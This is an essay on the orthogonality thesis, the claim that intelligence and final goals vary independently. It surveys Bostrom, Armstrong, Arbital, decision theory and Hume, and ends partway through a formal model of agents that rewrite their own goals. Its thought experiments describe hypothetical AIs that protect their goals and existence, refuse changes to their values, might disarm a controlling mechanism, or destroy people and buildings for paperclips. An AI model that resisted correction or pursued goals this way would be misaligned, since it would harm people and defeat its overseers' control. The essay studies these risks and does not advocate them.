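# The Orthogonality Thesis: Why What an Agent Wants Does Not Follow from What Is True of Its World

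## What the orthogonality thesis says

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. The usual wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Philosophers of artificial intelligence commonly illustrate the thesis with the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It may be brilliant at physics, business and persuasion, and it uses all of these skills to get more paperclips.

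"Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other. According to the thesis, an agent could exist at nearly every point on the graph, including those that combine enormous intelligence with a goal that strikes humans as idiotic. Besides paperclips, Bostrom mentions counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, and calculating the digits of pi forever. The picture is loose, since goals have no natural order along an axis.

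Bostrom's statement of the thesis needs its qualifier "more or less", because a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper-length defence of the thesis, goes further and calls it false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and some would need five planets' worth of material to write down. Armstrong excludes both kinds and argues that highly intelligent agents could have nearly any final goal of manageable complexity, provided the goal is not about how intelligent they are. Neither exclusion rules out the goals people argue over, such as making paperclips or promoting human welfare.

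### Goals, intelligence and rationality

In this debate, an agent is anything that chooses its actions for their results. A person is an agent, a computer program might be one, and Armstrong includes committees and corporations when they act like agents. His rough test for whether something has goals is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is presumably one of its goals.

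The orthogonality thesis is only about final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and not about instrumental goals, which it pursues only because it expects them to serve a final goal. A paperclip maximizer might study metallurgy, earn money and be charming to its neighbours, but it would drop any of these that stopped leading to paperclips. Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with a separate thesis, instrumental convergence, according to which agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same means, such as staying in existence. Two agents with entirely different final goals could therefore behave alike for a long time.

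Researchers often write down an agent's final goals as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score, with higher scores for outcomes the agent prefers. For the paperclip maximizer, the score can be the number of paperclips. A planner that searches for actions with high expected scores works the same way whatever the rule is. For agents built this way, the thesis looks almost trivial, since replacing the rule changes the goal and leaves the planner as it was. Armstrong doesn't rest his case on such agents because, as he points out, many agents, including humans, don't contain the rule as a separate part that anyone could replace.

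Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition doesn't include judging whether the ends are worth pursuing. Armstrong would have preferred the word "efficiency", and keeps "intelligence" only because everyone already uses it. The thesis sounds much stranger to someone who takes "intelligent" to mean wise, or a good judge of how to live, than to someone who takes it to mean "good at getting what it is after".

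Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because many philosophers use it in a richer sense, in which some preferences are irrational however skilfully an agent pursues them. He takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man will choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, even though he knows it will hurt and will mind it as much as anyone would when Tuesday arrives. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, which is all that "intelligence" requires here.

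One objection is that this wins the argument by definition. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article edited chiefly by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, replies that if a machine can build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture the energy of a star), refusing to call it intelligent does nothing to reduce what it can do. That seems to answer objections about the word, but not the critic who thinks that skill at planning cannot in fact grow very far without bringing certain goals with it. That critic has a real disagreement with Bostrom, and how serious it is depends on which version of the thesis is being discussed.

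### Three claims under one name

The weak form of the thesis is that for almost any goal, some possible highly intelligent agent pursues it. This claim is about all possible designs, so the limits of one design don't count against it. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can only care about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to make AIXI-tl care about creating huge diamonds in the world, but that doesn't refute the weak form as long as some other design could want them.

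Refuting the weak form would require finding a large family of coherent, achievable goals that no highly intelligent agent of any design could have. A single peculiar goal would not be enough, because the weak form covers only "almost" all goals. A proof that every mind above a certain level of intelligence must lose interest in paperclips, and in everything comparably pointless, would refute it.

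The strong form adds that such an agent need be no more complicated or less capable than the difficulty of the goal itself requires. In Arbital's example, aliens credibly offer humans a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip they make. Humans would have no special intellectual trouble with this. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce, look for a plan that produces a lot of them, and keep eating in the meantime. The thesis does not cover goals they could not achieve for any amount of money, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as a superintelligence that makes them for pay.

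The strong form is therefore false if wanting paperclips handicaps an agent in a way that being paid to make them does not. Suppose an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and this blind spot damaged its thinking about everything else. Paperclip maximizers would still be possible, so the weak form would stand, but an agent paid to make paperclips would outthink them. According to Arbital, it would also count against the strong form if an agent found it unusually hard to keep a strange goal while rewriting itself, or to build successors that shared it. Defenders can't treat that problem as part of the difficulty of the goal itself.

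In the comments on the Arbital article, Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximizer could be, for example, 95 percent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as advanced technologically. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, under which any gap in efficiency must shrink towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. He thought 99 percent confidence in the thesis was much too high even if 50 percent efficiency were enough, though by that standard he would call it "very likely". He also thought the thesis was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. He was worried about a world in which systems that simply want to expand their own influence have a built-in advantage, and a humane superintelligence can't keep up with them. People tend to imagine the failure of the thesis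 as good news because they picture a paperclip maximizer coming to see that its goal is mistaken.

The developmental claim is that, in AI systems people actually build, greater capability does little to determine which goals the systems have. It concerns what particular engineers get from particular methods, so it could be false even if both the weak and the strong form were true. It would be false if nearly every workable way of making a system more capable also pushed it towards the same few goals, whether good or bad.

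Richard Ngo's *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* discusses a close relative of this claim, which the researcher Ben Garfinkel named the "process orthogonality thesis". It holds when making a system capable and giving it goals don't interfere with each other. Ngo thinks one has to judge this method by method. Monte Carlo tree search, a technique for playing games, explores possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. A programmer can flip the sign of every score and get a program that is very good at losing. By contrast, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had many chess-specific rules of thumb built into its search. Its designers would have had to change those before it could play intelligently for any other objective.

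Critics and defenders are often arguing about different versions of the thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip story as highly unrealistic because it assumes an "absolute separation" of intelligence and values, whereas evolved creatures learn what they need to survive and flourish. That may be true, but it is evidence about how minds come to exist, so it bears far more on the developmental claim than on the weak form. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, is more careful. It grants that pure reason cannot force a goal on a mind, and argues only that competition among agents will favour goals that lead through intelligence itself.

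*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many people misread "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated", which would mean that knowing how intelligent an agent is gives no information about what it wants. The post reports a small poll on what the thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 people chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, though an early comment attacking the statistical reading may have swayed them. The samples are tiny, and some of the 14 may have meant only that neither intelligence nor goals logically implies the other. Bostrom never treated all goals as equally likely to occur. In the 2012 paper, he expects an AI with a simple goal like counting sand to be easier to build than one with human-like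 values.

Even advocates of the thesis have combined distinct claims. In an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan published in 2016, Yudkowsky's summary of the thesis includes the statements that intelligence can serve any compact goal, that AIs are "not automatically nice", and that moral internalism (here, the view that anyone who understands what is right is thereby motivated to do it) is false. Caplan agreed about niceness and guessed that the other statements were roughly synonymous with it. They are not, because if every possible superintelligence could want only its own survival, AIs would not be automatically nice, but the weak form of the thesis would still be false.

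*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction. Its strong thesis is that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, and its weak thesis is that each such pairing is possible in at least one environment.

### Where the thesis came from

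Yudkowsky originally held the opposite view. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he writes that in 1997 he believed a superintelligence would be moral and that creating one was therefore the right thing to do. He thought of "should" as inherently compelling, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it. He had not noticed his assumption that whatever could compel an arbitrary mind must be what humans mean by "right".

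By 2008 he was arguing nearly the reverse. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* he wrote that almost any logically consistent property you can imagine belongs to at least one possible mind. If so, "What will AIs want?" is a bad question, because "AIs" covers too many different kinds of minds.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the paperclip maximizer to a 2003 paper by Bostrom, so the example is older than the thesis it illustrates. The 2012 paper supplied the name, the definition and a comparison with David Hume's view that beliefs alone do not motivate. Armstrong published a defence in 2013, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the thesis to a much larger readership in 2014. The book, as quoted in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), describes intelligence and final goals as "independent variables". It does so "with some caveats", but the phrase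 must have encouraged people to misread the thesis as a statistical claim.

These writings all argued against the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine will become benevolent without anyone making it so. Armstrong, introducing a forum version of *General purpose intelligence*, describes this as the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". He says the paper succeeds if it forces people who hold that view to argue for it rather than treat it as the default. He cites A. Kornai and M. R. Waser, who had already argued for it. Kornai built on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents, and Waser held that certain moralities are attractors towards which AIs will drift. The thesis also contradicts a related, pessimistic belief that Arbital describes, that any AI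 will end up caring only about its own survival.

The article's editors know of nobody familiar with the more advanced arguments who still expects every sufficiently capable AI to adopt human-friendly final goals automatically. The editors support the thesis themselves, which makes their account of the field slightly less reliable.

The thesis does not imply that values are arbitrary or that morality is relative. It describes which minds could exist, so a person can consistently believe both that cruelty is objectively wrong and that a brilliant, cruel agent is possible. It also does not imply that any particular AI will be hostile. Bostrom's graph of possible minds includes kind superintelligences as well as paperclip maximizers, and Arbital gives two main reasons for discussing the thesis: a nice AI is possible, and a botched attempt to build one will not turn out nice by itself. Bostrom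 adds in a footnote that a possible goal is not necessarily easy to install, even for someone who already knows how to build the intelligence. He also denies that the thesis makes superintelligent agents unpredictable. If competent designers succeed in giving a machine a stable goal, the obvious prediction is that it will pursue that goal, and that greater intelligence will make it more resourceful in doing so.

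## How beliefs and preferences are kept apart in a decision

Any agent that plans has to estimate what each possible action would lead to, and it has to prefer some outcomes to others. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, treats these separately. In its standard version, expected utility theory, probabilities represent an agent's beliefs and utilities represent its preferences. The agent combines the two only when it works out what to do.

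### The expected-utility rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the theory with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She can't control whether it rains. If she leaves the umbrella at home, her stroll will be very comfortable in dry weather and miserable in the rain. If she takes it, her stroll will be fairly comfortable either way. To decide, she needs to know how likely rain is and how much she would mind getting wet, and she can't work out either from the other.

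The general rule works the same way. The agent lists the states the world might be in and gives each state w a probability, P(w). For each action a, it gives a utility, U, to the outcome that a would produce in each state. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(outcome of a in w), summed over every state w

Leonard Savage, an American mathematician, gave the theory its best-known form in 1954. In his system, agents have beliefs about states of the world and desires about outcomes. The formula works only if the agent's choice doesn't change how likely the states are. A smoker who counts "I live to eighty" as a state of the world is misusing the formula, because smoking makes that state less likely. In Savage's system, the states should be facts she can't change, such as how her body reacts to smoke.

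Both P and U must follow rules. An agent's probabilities must add up to one, and when it learns something for certain, its new probabilities should equal its old ones conditional on what it has learned. The rules for U come from rules about preferences. An agent should be able to compare any two options, and its preferences shouldn't run in a circle. Suppose someone is happy to swap X for Y and Y for Z, but strictly prefers X to Z. If she starts with X, she will make both swaps and then pay a little to get X back. She ends up with what she started with but less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle.

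Two further rules cover gambles. Roughly, an agent must be willing to risk a bad outcome for some gain if the probability of the bad outcome is low enough, and any part that two gambles share should not affect which one it prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent obeys all four rules exactly when its preferences can be represented as maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

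The numbers in a utility function contain less information than they seem to. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds a guaranteed trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. Utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff describe her preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5.

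None of the rules is about Cardiff, so a traveller with the reverse ranking can obey them just as well, and so can an agent that ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside what it would be appropriate to desire. The rules for P likewise don't depend on what the agent wants. An agent could have perfectly accurate probabilities for every state of the world and still coherently have any consistent utility function.

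Savage needed explicit axioms to keep beliefs and preferences apart. One requires that learning which state the world is in not change how the agent ranks outcomes. Another, roughly, requires that the prize not affect the agent's judgment of the odds, so someone who would rather bet on rain than on snow when the prize is a bicycle must also prefer to bet on rain when the prize is a house. Savage therefore assumed that belief and desire are separate. His theory does not show that every intelligent agent must keep them separate, but it does show that agents who do can be coherent. That result is useful for the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some suitable agent be possible.

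Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, improves an agent's decisions by making its probabilities more accurate and helping it find better actions to compare. Neither improvement requires a change to its utility function, U.

### Four agents and an iron mine

An artificial agent running a factory might have to choose between two policies. Policy A makes 100 paperclips if iron ore is plentiful and nothing otherwise. Policy B always makes 40 paperclips and 40 staples. The agent could be optimistic, assigning a probability of 0.7 to the ore being plentiful, or pessimistic, assigning 0.2. Its final goal could be paperclips or staples, and its utility is the number of that item made. Combining each belief with each goal gives four possible agents.

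| Final goal | Probability of plentiful ore | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 0.7 | 70 | 40 | A |
| Paperclips | 0.2 | 20 | 40 | B |
| Staples | 0.7 | 0 | 40 | B |
| Staples | 0.2 | 0 | 40 | B |

All four agents are coherent. The optimistic paperclip agent and the optimistic staple agent agree about the ore but choose differently because they want different things. The two paperclip agents choose differently because they disagree about the ore. A paperclip agent's break-even point is a probability of 0.4, where A and B both have an expected output of 40 paperclips. A staple agent has no break-even point because A never makes staples. Three of the four agents choose B, so an observer who sees only that choice can't tell which of the three made it.

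Suppose the optimistic paperclip agent now commissions a survey of the ground. The survey result is "poor" 10% of the time where ore is plentiful and 90% of the time where ore is scarce. This time the result is "poor". Before the survey, the agent assigned a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to plentiful ore with a poor result, and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to scarce ore with a poor result. Its new probability of plentiful ore is therefore 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21. Policy A's expected output is now about 21 paperclips and B's is still 40, so the agent switches to B.

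The agent's preferences have not changed. Each paperclip adds as much to its utility as before, and each staple still adds nothing. An optimistic staple agent that read the same report would revise its probability by the same amount but continue with B.

### Logical, causal and statistical independence

The four agents show that these beliefs and goals are logically independent, meaning that neither belief entails or rules out either goal. An agent's beliefs and goals can still influence each other, and knowing one can still give a clue to the other, though people often take "independent" to rule out such connections.

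Goals influence beliefs by affecting what an agent bothers to find out. Without the survey, the optimistic paperclip agent expects 70 paperclips. With it, the agent can choose A after a good report and B after a poor one. A good report followed by plentiful ore has a probability of 0.63 and yields 100 paperclips, while a poor report has a probability of 0.34 and leads to 40, so the agent's expectation rises to 76.6. It should be willing to give up as many as 6.6 paperclips for the survey. The staple agent would choose B whatever the report, so it shouldn't give up any staples. After a few years of such decisions, the paperclip agent would probably know a lot more geology, and its goal would have caused many of its beliefs without being evidence for any of them.

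Beliefs can also change goals. People who decide that they ought to like coffee, and keep drinking it, often end up liking it. Bostrom describes an agent whose complicated utility function takes up memory. If the agent comes to believe that one part of the function will almost never make a difference, it may delete that part to save resources. The belief helps cause the deletion but doesn't entail it, since an agent with the same belief and plenty of spare memory could leave its utility function unchanged.

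Whether beliefs and goals are statistically independent depends on the population of agents. Suppose a company builds 100 factory agents, and mostly gives the goal of making paperclips to those it puts near rich mines and the goal of making staples to the rest. It might end up with 45 paperclip agents that expect plentiful ore, 45 staple agents that expect scarce ore, and five of each of the other two kinds. If one of these agents expects plentiful ore, there is a 90% chance that it wants paperclips. This correlation comes from how the company assigns goals and locations. It wouldn't show that a staple agent that expects plentiful ore is impossible, even if the company had never built one. It would also be a mistake to read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated" and expect the four kinds to be equally common because all four are possible.

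### Preferences that depend on the facts

Preferences over actions depend on facts, because P is one of the things that determine them in the formula. The paperclip agent preferred policy A to policy B only because of what it expected each to produce, so its preference changed when it read the survey. So many preferences change when people learn something that it may seem obvious that preferences in general follow from facts, but what changed here was a preference over actions.

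What looks like an outcome can leave open facts that matter to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. She prefers lemonade if it will be hot and cocoa if it will be cold, so a new forecast can reverse her preference between the drinks. Her preferences can stay the same if the outcomes include the weather. She ranks lemonade on a hot day above cocoa on a hot day, and cocoa on a cold day above lemonade on a cold day, and a new forecast need not change either ranking. If she also cares whether a lemonade-loving friend will be there, the outcomes must include that too. An outcome is fully described when it settles everything that matters to the agent.

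In the eighteenth century, David Hume drew nearly the same line in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. In his view, people can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. Someone might long for a piece of fruit because he thinks it delicious, but the longing stops once he is convinced that it isn't. He might want to do something as a means to an end, but he loses interest once he learns that it won't work. Even then, Hume thought, the fault lies in the judgment and not in the passion, which in terms of the formula means that P was wrong.

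A puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais shows a difficulty with fully described outcomes, though. In a lottery with 100 tickets, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 tickets and nothing on the last one. Many take the certain money. They then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing on the rest, and many choose the $2,500. Making both choices breaks the rules. The two situations differ only in 66 tickets, which pay $2,400 in the first and nothing in the second whichever option a person picks, so those tickets shouldn't affect the choice.

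A defender of these people can say that the outcomes were badly described. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than just getting nothing, because of the regret, and the choices are coherent once the outcome includes that regret. That seems fair, but someone could use the same move to make any pattern of choices coherent. Whenever a new fact seemed to change what an agent ultimately wanted, a defender of the separation between beliefs and preferences could add the fact to the description of the outcome and insist that the agent's preferences had never changed.

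One response is to accept that expected utility theory can't rule out any pattern of choices, and to treat it as a way of organizing an agent's beliefs and desires. This does little damage to the orthogonality thesis, since the theory then can't rule out making paperclips either. But it does mean that fully described preferences are stable partly because of how they are described. Other philosophers want to limit the distinctions between outcomes that an agent can reasonably care about. Such a limit would be a standard beyond coherence, and a critic could try to use it to condemn the paperclip maximizer's goal. To refute the thesis, the critic would also need to show that an agent that violates the standard must be worse at prediction or planning.

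### Hume on "is" and "ought"

Hume's most famous remark on facts and values comes at the end of a chapter in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in which he argues that reason alone doesn't reveal the difference between virtue and vice. He complains that writers on morality start with statements about what is the case, perhaps about God or human affairs, and then suddenly move on to what people ought to do, without explaining "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" of a completely different kind. He asks for an explanation and plainly doubts that anyone can supply one.

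In an example from Arbital, a person looks out of the window, sees that the sun is shining and works out that it must be warm outside. To conclude that she ought to go out, she needs another premise, such as that it is better to be warm than cold. That premise may be so obvious that nobody would think to state it, but it contains the word "better", and she didn't get it by looking out of the window.

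Hume's remark about "ought" concerns which conclusions follow from which premises, but he also made a claim about preferences themselves. He held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...", or to choose one's own ruin to spare a complete stranger some slight discomfort.

Hume argues that a passion doesn't represent anything. Being angry, on his view, is like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. Only an inaccurate copy of something can conflict with reason, and a passion isn't a copy of anything. Denying that passions represent anything seems too strong, because a desire for fruit is plainly about fruit. But he may need only the weaker point that a desire for fruit isn't a claim that there is any fruit, so an empty bowl doesn't make it false.

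Decision theorists are stricter than Hume in one way. They criticize circular preferences, even when each preference is acceptable on its own. But a person who consistently ranks an unscratched finger above the survival of the world, and never accepts a series of trades that is sure to lose him money, passes every test they apply. Arbital adds that his preference wouldn't stop him from having an accurate picture of the world or finding effective ways to protect his finger.

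### A machine that answers only factual questions

Arbital relies on the observation that an agent can discover a large body of simple facts from observations and other simple facts, without first deciding what is better than what. For example, whether it is better to be outdoors may depend on whether the sun is shining, but not the other way around. This observation is weaker than a claim about whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is", so the orthogonality thesis doesn't require settling that question.

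Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006), considers the claim that people with less than five dollars a day are living in poverty, and expects economists to disagree about whether it is a value judgment. He argues that the factual and evaluative parts of some economic statements cannot be separated, even in logic. This doesn't affect a paperclip maximizer, which needs to count paperclips and has no use for a word like "poverty". Someone designing an agent to end poverty would have more difficulty, because they would have to decide what poverty is before the agent could count the poor.

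Arbital prefers to describe the paperclip maximizer as a machine that deals only with factual questions, rather than as an agent with its own values, in which "more paperclips" takes the place of the human "better". The machine works out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and which policy would produce a lot of them. Both questions have true or false answers, and a human accountant with no interest in paperclips could try to answer them. The machine then carries out the policy with the highest number. If it takes a person apart for raw materials, it has correctly calculated that this will produce more paperclips. It has formed no opinion about the value of human life, because it has never considered the question.

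On Arbital's preferred reading, when the machine rewrites its own code, it calculates how many paperclips the new code would produce. It doesn't calculate what is good or justified. Thinking of the machine as having a rival system of values instead raises the question of why such an intelligent agent can't see that the human system is better justified. People who watched the machine rewrite its code would learn something about which programs make paperclips, but they wouldn't learn that making paperclips is as justified as being kind, or anything else about ethics.

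Arbital acknowledges a gap in this picture. No real agent can think about everything, so it has to decide which experiments to run and which questions deserve its time. That decision seems to bring a judgment about what is better into reasoning that was supposed to be purely factual. The factory example suggests how a paperclip maximizer could make it. The agent can rank inquiries by their value in paperclips, which is 6.6 for the survey, and do the most valuable ones first.

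A factory agent that got its sums wrong would order the wrong amount of ore and make fewer paperclips, so it would do worse by its own standard. Wanting paperclips instead of staples would not make it any worse at predicting the mine's yield. This difference answers an objection that a sceptic might raise: if a differently built mind could rank paperclips above curing cancer, one could also believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and nobody takes that as a sign that arithmetic and intelligence are independent. Arbital concedes that the parallel holds for the crudest version of the argument, which appeals only to the fact that different causes inside a mind produce different judgments.

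### If Hume was wrong about motivation

Writers on AI often mention Hume when discussing orthogonality. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) links the thesis to his view that reason is the slave of the passions. If the thesis depended on Hume, it would depend on one side of an old dispute. Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Many philosophers think instead that believing an action is right can be enough to motivate a person.

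The American philosopher David Lewis tried to settle the dispute with expected utility theory. He reasoned that if beliefs about goodness can play the role of desires, then how much an agent desires something must be necessarily connected to how confident it is that the thing would be good. He claimed to prove that an agent with such a connection would become incoherent as its beliefs changed, which would have made Hume's view close to a theorem. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have since described connections between belief and desire that Lewis's argument doesn't rule out, and H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley argue that his proof relies on a false assumption. It is therefore doubtful that coherence prohibits an agent from desiring what it believes to be good, although coherence doesn't require it to.

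Bostrom says his thesis can draw support from Hume's theory of motivation but doesn't presuppose it, and he gives three ways the thesis could be true even if beliefs can motivate by themselves.

An agent's other desires might outweigh the motivation it gets from a moral belief. Suppose a factory agent comes to believe that demolishing a hospital for its steel would be wrong, and this belief makes it reluctant to do so. If its desire for paperclips is far stronger than that reluctance, it will demolish the hospital anyway. This argument assumes that moral beliefs have limited power to motivate, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks that fully understanding what is right would override every other desire.

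Alternatively, an agent might be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense and never acquire the motivating beliefs, or any beliefs about what is good. This is easy to accept for an agent that works only on metallurgy, but harder for one that has to predict what people will do, because people constantly argue about right and wrong and often act on their conclusions. Such an agent would need accurate beliefs about human moral opinions, and Bostrom's reply requires that it could have them without adopting those opinions.

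Finally, a powerful machine might not have beliefs and desires in anything like the human sense. Bostrom suggests the neutral term "optimization process" for a system that steers the world towards some result by means so alien that nothing inside it works like a human belief or desire. A theory about how human beliefs produce human motives wouldn't apply to such a system. This is the weakest of the three arguments for the thesis, because Bostrom has to add that designers could build the system to pursue any given final goal, which is most of what the thesis claims. It is more useful as a warning against assuming that every capable machine has a human kind of psychology.

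## Arguments that intelligent agents with almost any goal are possible

Decision theory allows an agent to want only paperclips, but this doesn't show that a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist, since real minds may face limits that the theory leaves out. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis offer further arguments, ranging from a remark about how many minds are possible to mathematical descriptions of agents that can be given almost any goal.

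### The number of possible minds

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* argues that "artificial intelligence" covers every possible mind outside the tiny region that humans occupy, though people tend to think of AIs as a single foreign tribe with its own customs. If designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. Each one could disprove a claim that every mind has some property, or prove a claim that at least one mind has it. The weak form of the thesis needs only one highly intelligent mind for each goal, so the large number of designs seems to support it.

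But a huge number of chances helps little if they all fail for the same reason. Anton Geraschenko (2016), commenting on the main article about the thesis, compared the argument to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers. In fact, none of the infinitely many integers does. The argument would also support the possibility of brilliant minds with circular preferences, which defenders of the thesis usually exclude. Yudkowsky agreed that the argument "doesn't finish the story" and would prove far too much if it did, but he valued it for getting people to stop asking what this new species wants. On its own, the argument shows at most that each goal belongs to some possible mind, which might be feeble or badly confused.

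Armstrong starts from the enormous variety of human goals, citing religious saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. He argues that an AI could have any goal a person has ever had, if only because it could be a digital copy of that person's brain. Designers could then make the goal more extreme, for instance by rewarding the copy of a saint for ever more saintly behaviour. This argument rests on firmer evidence than a count of hypothetical designs, but it mostly concerns minds about as intelligent as humans.

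### Wanting paperclips without being paid

The example of aliens who pay a million dollars per paperclip provides a better argument, because it is specifically about goals. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same questions about plans as someone who wants the money, and the answers don't depend on why anyone wants the paperclips. If humans could answer these questions well for pay, an equally capable agent that simply wants paperclips should be able to as well. This supports the strong form of the thesis, which uses the paid agent as its standard of comparison.

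A sceptic could reply that people are good at earning money because of everything else they care about, and that an agent without those concerns would be worse at it. Armstrong suggests a way to include such a worker in the AI itself. Many people would work hard at almost anything with a gun to their head, and the threat wouldn't make them less intelligent. His AI would contain both the gunman and the victim. One simple part measures progress towards a goal and punishes or erases the rest of the system if there isn't enough. The rest can be any intelligent system that cares above all about its own survival.

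The combined system would work towards whatever goal the gunman can measure. It is less clear that it would want that goal for its own sake, since the intelligent part wants only to survive and might try to disarm the gunman. Armstrong expects a humanlike victim to absorb the goal quickly, as some hostages come to share their captors' aims. If that didn't happen, guarding against the victim would take effort that a plain paperclip maximizer wouldn't need. The design is therefore better evidence for the weak form than for the strong form.

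Arbital argues that an agent that wants only to make paperclips could still be a good scientist, even without curiosity. If someone can see that examining paperclips all day and never discovering electromagnetism would be a mistake, they have found a better plan for making paperclips, and an agent at least as intelligent would find it too. It would study electromagnetism because it expected the knowledge to help it make more paperclips, just as the factory agent was willing to pay for a survey of the mine.

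What a paperclip maximizer learned would still depend on its goal, much as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that what evolved organisms learn depends on their needs. But an agent that wants to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips can use most of physics and, while humans are around, a good deal of psychology.

A subtler objection is that an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them than one that wants them for paperclips. If so, the most capable agents would all be hoarders. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* answers by tracing a plan in detail. An agent that wants to make paperclips needs matter, so it builds probes to explore space. To build a probe, it has to bring materials together, so it lays rails for a cart of titanium, and to do that it has to move a particular lever. A hoarder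 would need almost exactly the same plan, because nearly all of the thinking goes into steps like these and very little into what happens to the matter at the end.

Both agents also have to make sure that no step ruins a later one. Good chess programs already work like this. They look for the move that gives the best chance of winning and protect the queen when that helps, rather than having one part that protects the queen and another that fights for the centre, each regardless of the consequences.

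Some goals may still require extra checks. An agent that cared about the welfare of all conscious beings, for example, might have to make sure that none of its own computing processes was conscious. Arbital supposes that such checks take 5% more computation, and argues that the agent should accept this because helpers that needed less computation but never gave back the resources they hoarded would be useless to it. This explains why the agent wouldn't turn itself into a hoarder, but doesn't show that it could keep up with a rival that was a hoarder from the start.

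### Gandhi and the pill

Arbital argues that an agent that begins with a strange goal would not abandon it after some thought, using a story about Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that he would murder people after taking it. He might be happy with his new desires afterward, but he has to decide before taking the pill, and he judges the decision by what he wants now.

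A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse a pill that made it benevolent, because its later self would make fewer paperclips. Even if it knew that its later self would be glad of the change, it would have no reason to take the pill unless that gladness somehow led to more paperclips.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized this reasoning and found that it holds only for some agents. In their model, an agent chooses an action at each step and can also choose its utility function for the next step. Whether it keeps its goal depends on how it predicts and evaluates the future.

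Suppose a factory agent can make 100 paperclips a day for ten days. On the first day, it can choose to replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest possible score. The change would take effect overnight, and the agent would then stop making paperclips.

- A "realistic" agent predicts what its changed self would do, and scores the result by its present goal. It expects 1,000 paperclips if it stays as it is and 100 if it changes, so it refuses.
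- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future day by whatever utility function it will have on that day. After the change, every day gets the highest score, so it accepts.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present goal but doesn't realise that the change would affect its behaviour. It expects 1,000 paperclips either way, so it is indifferent and may change itself by accident.

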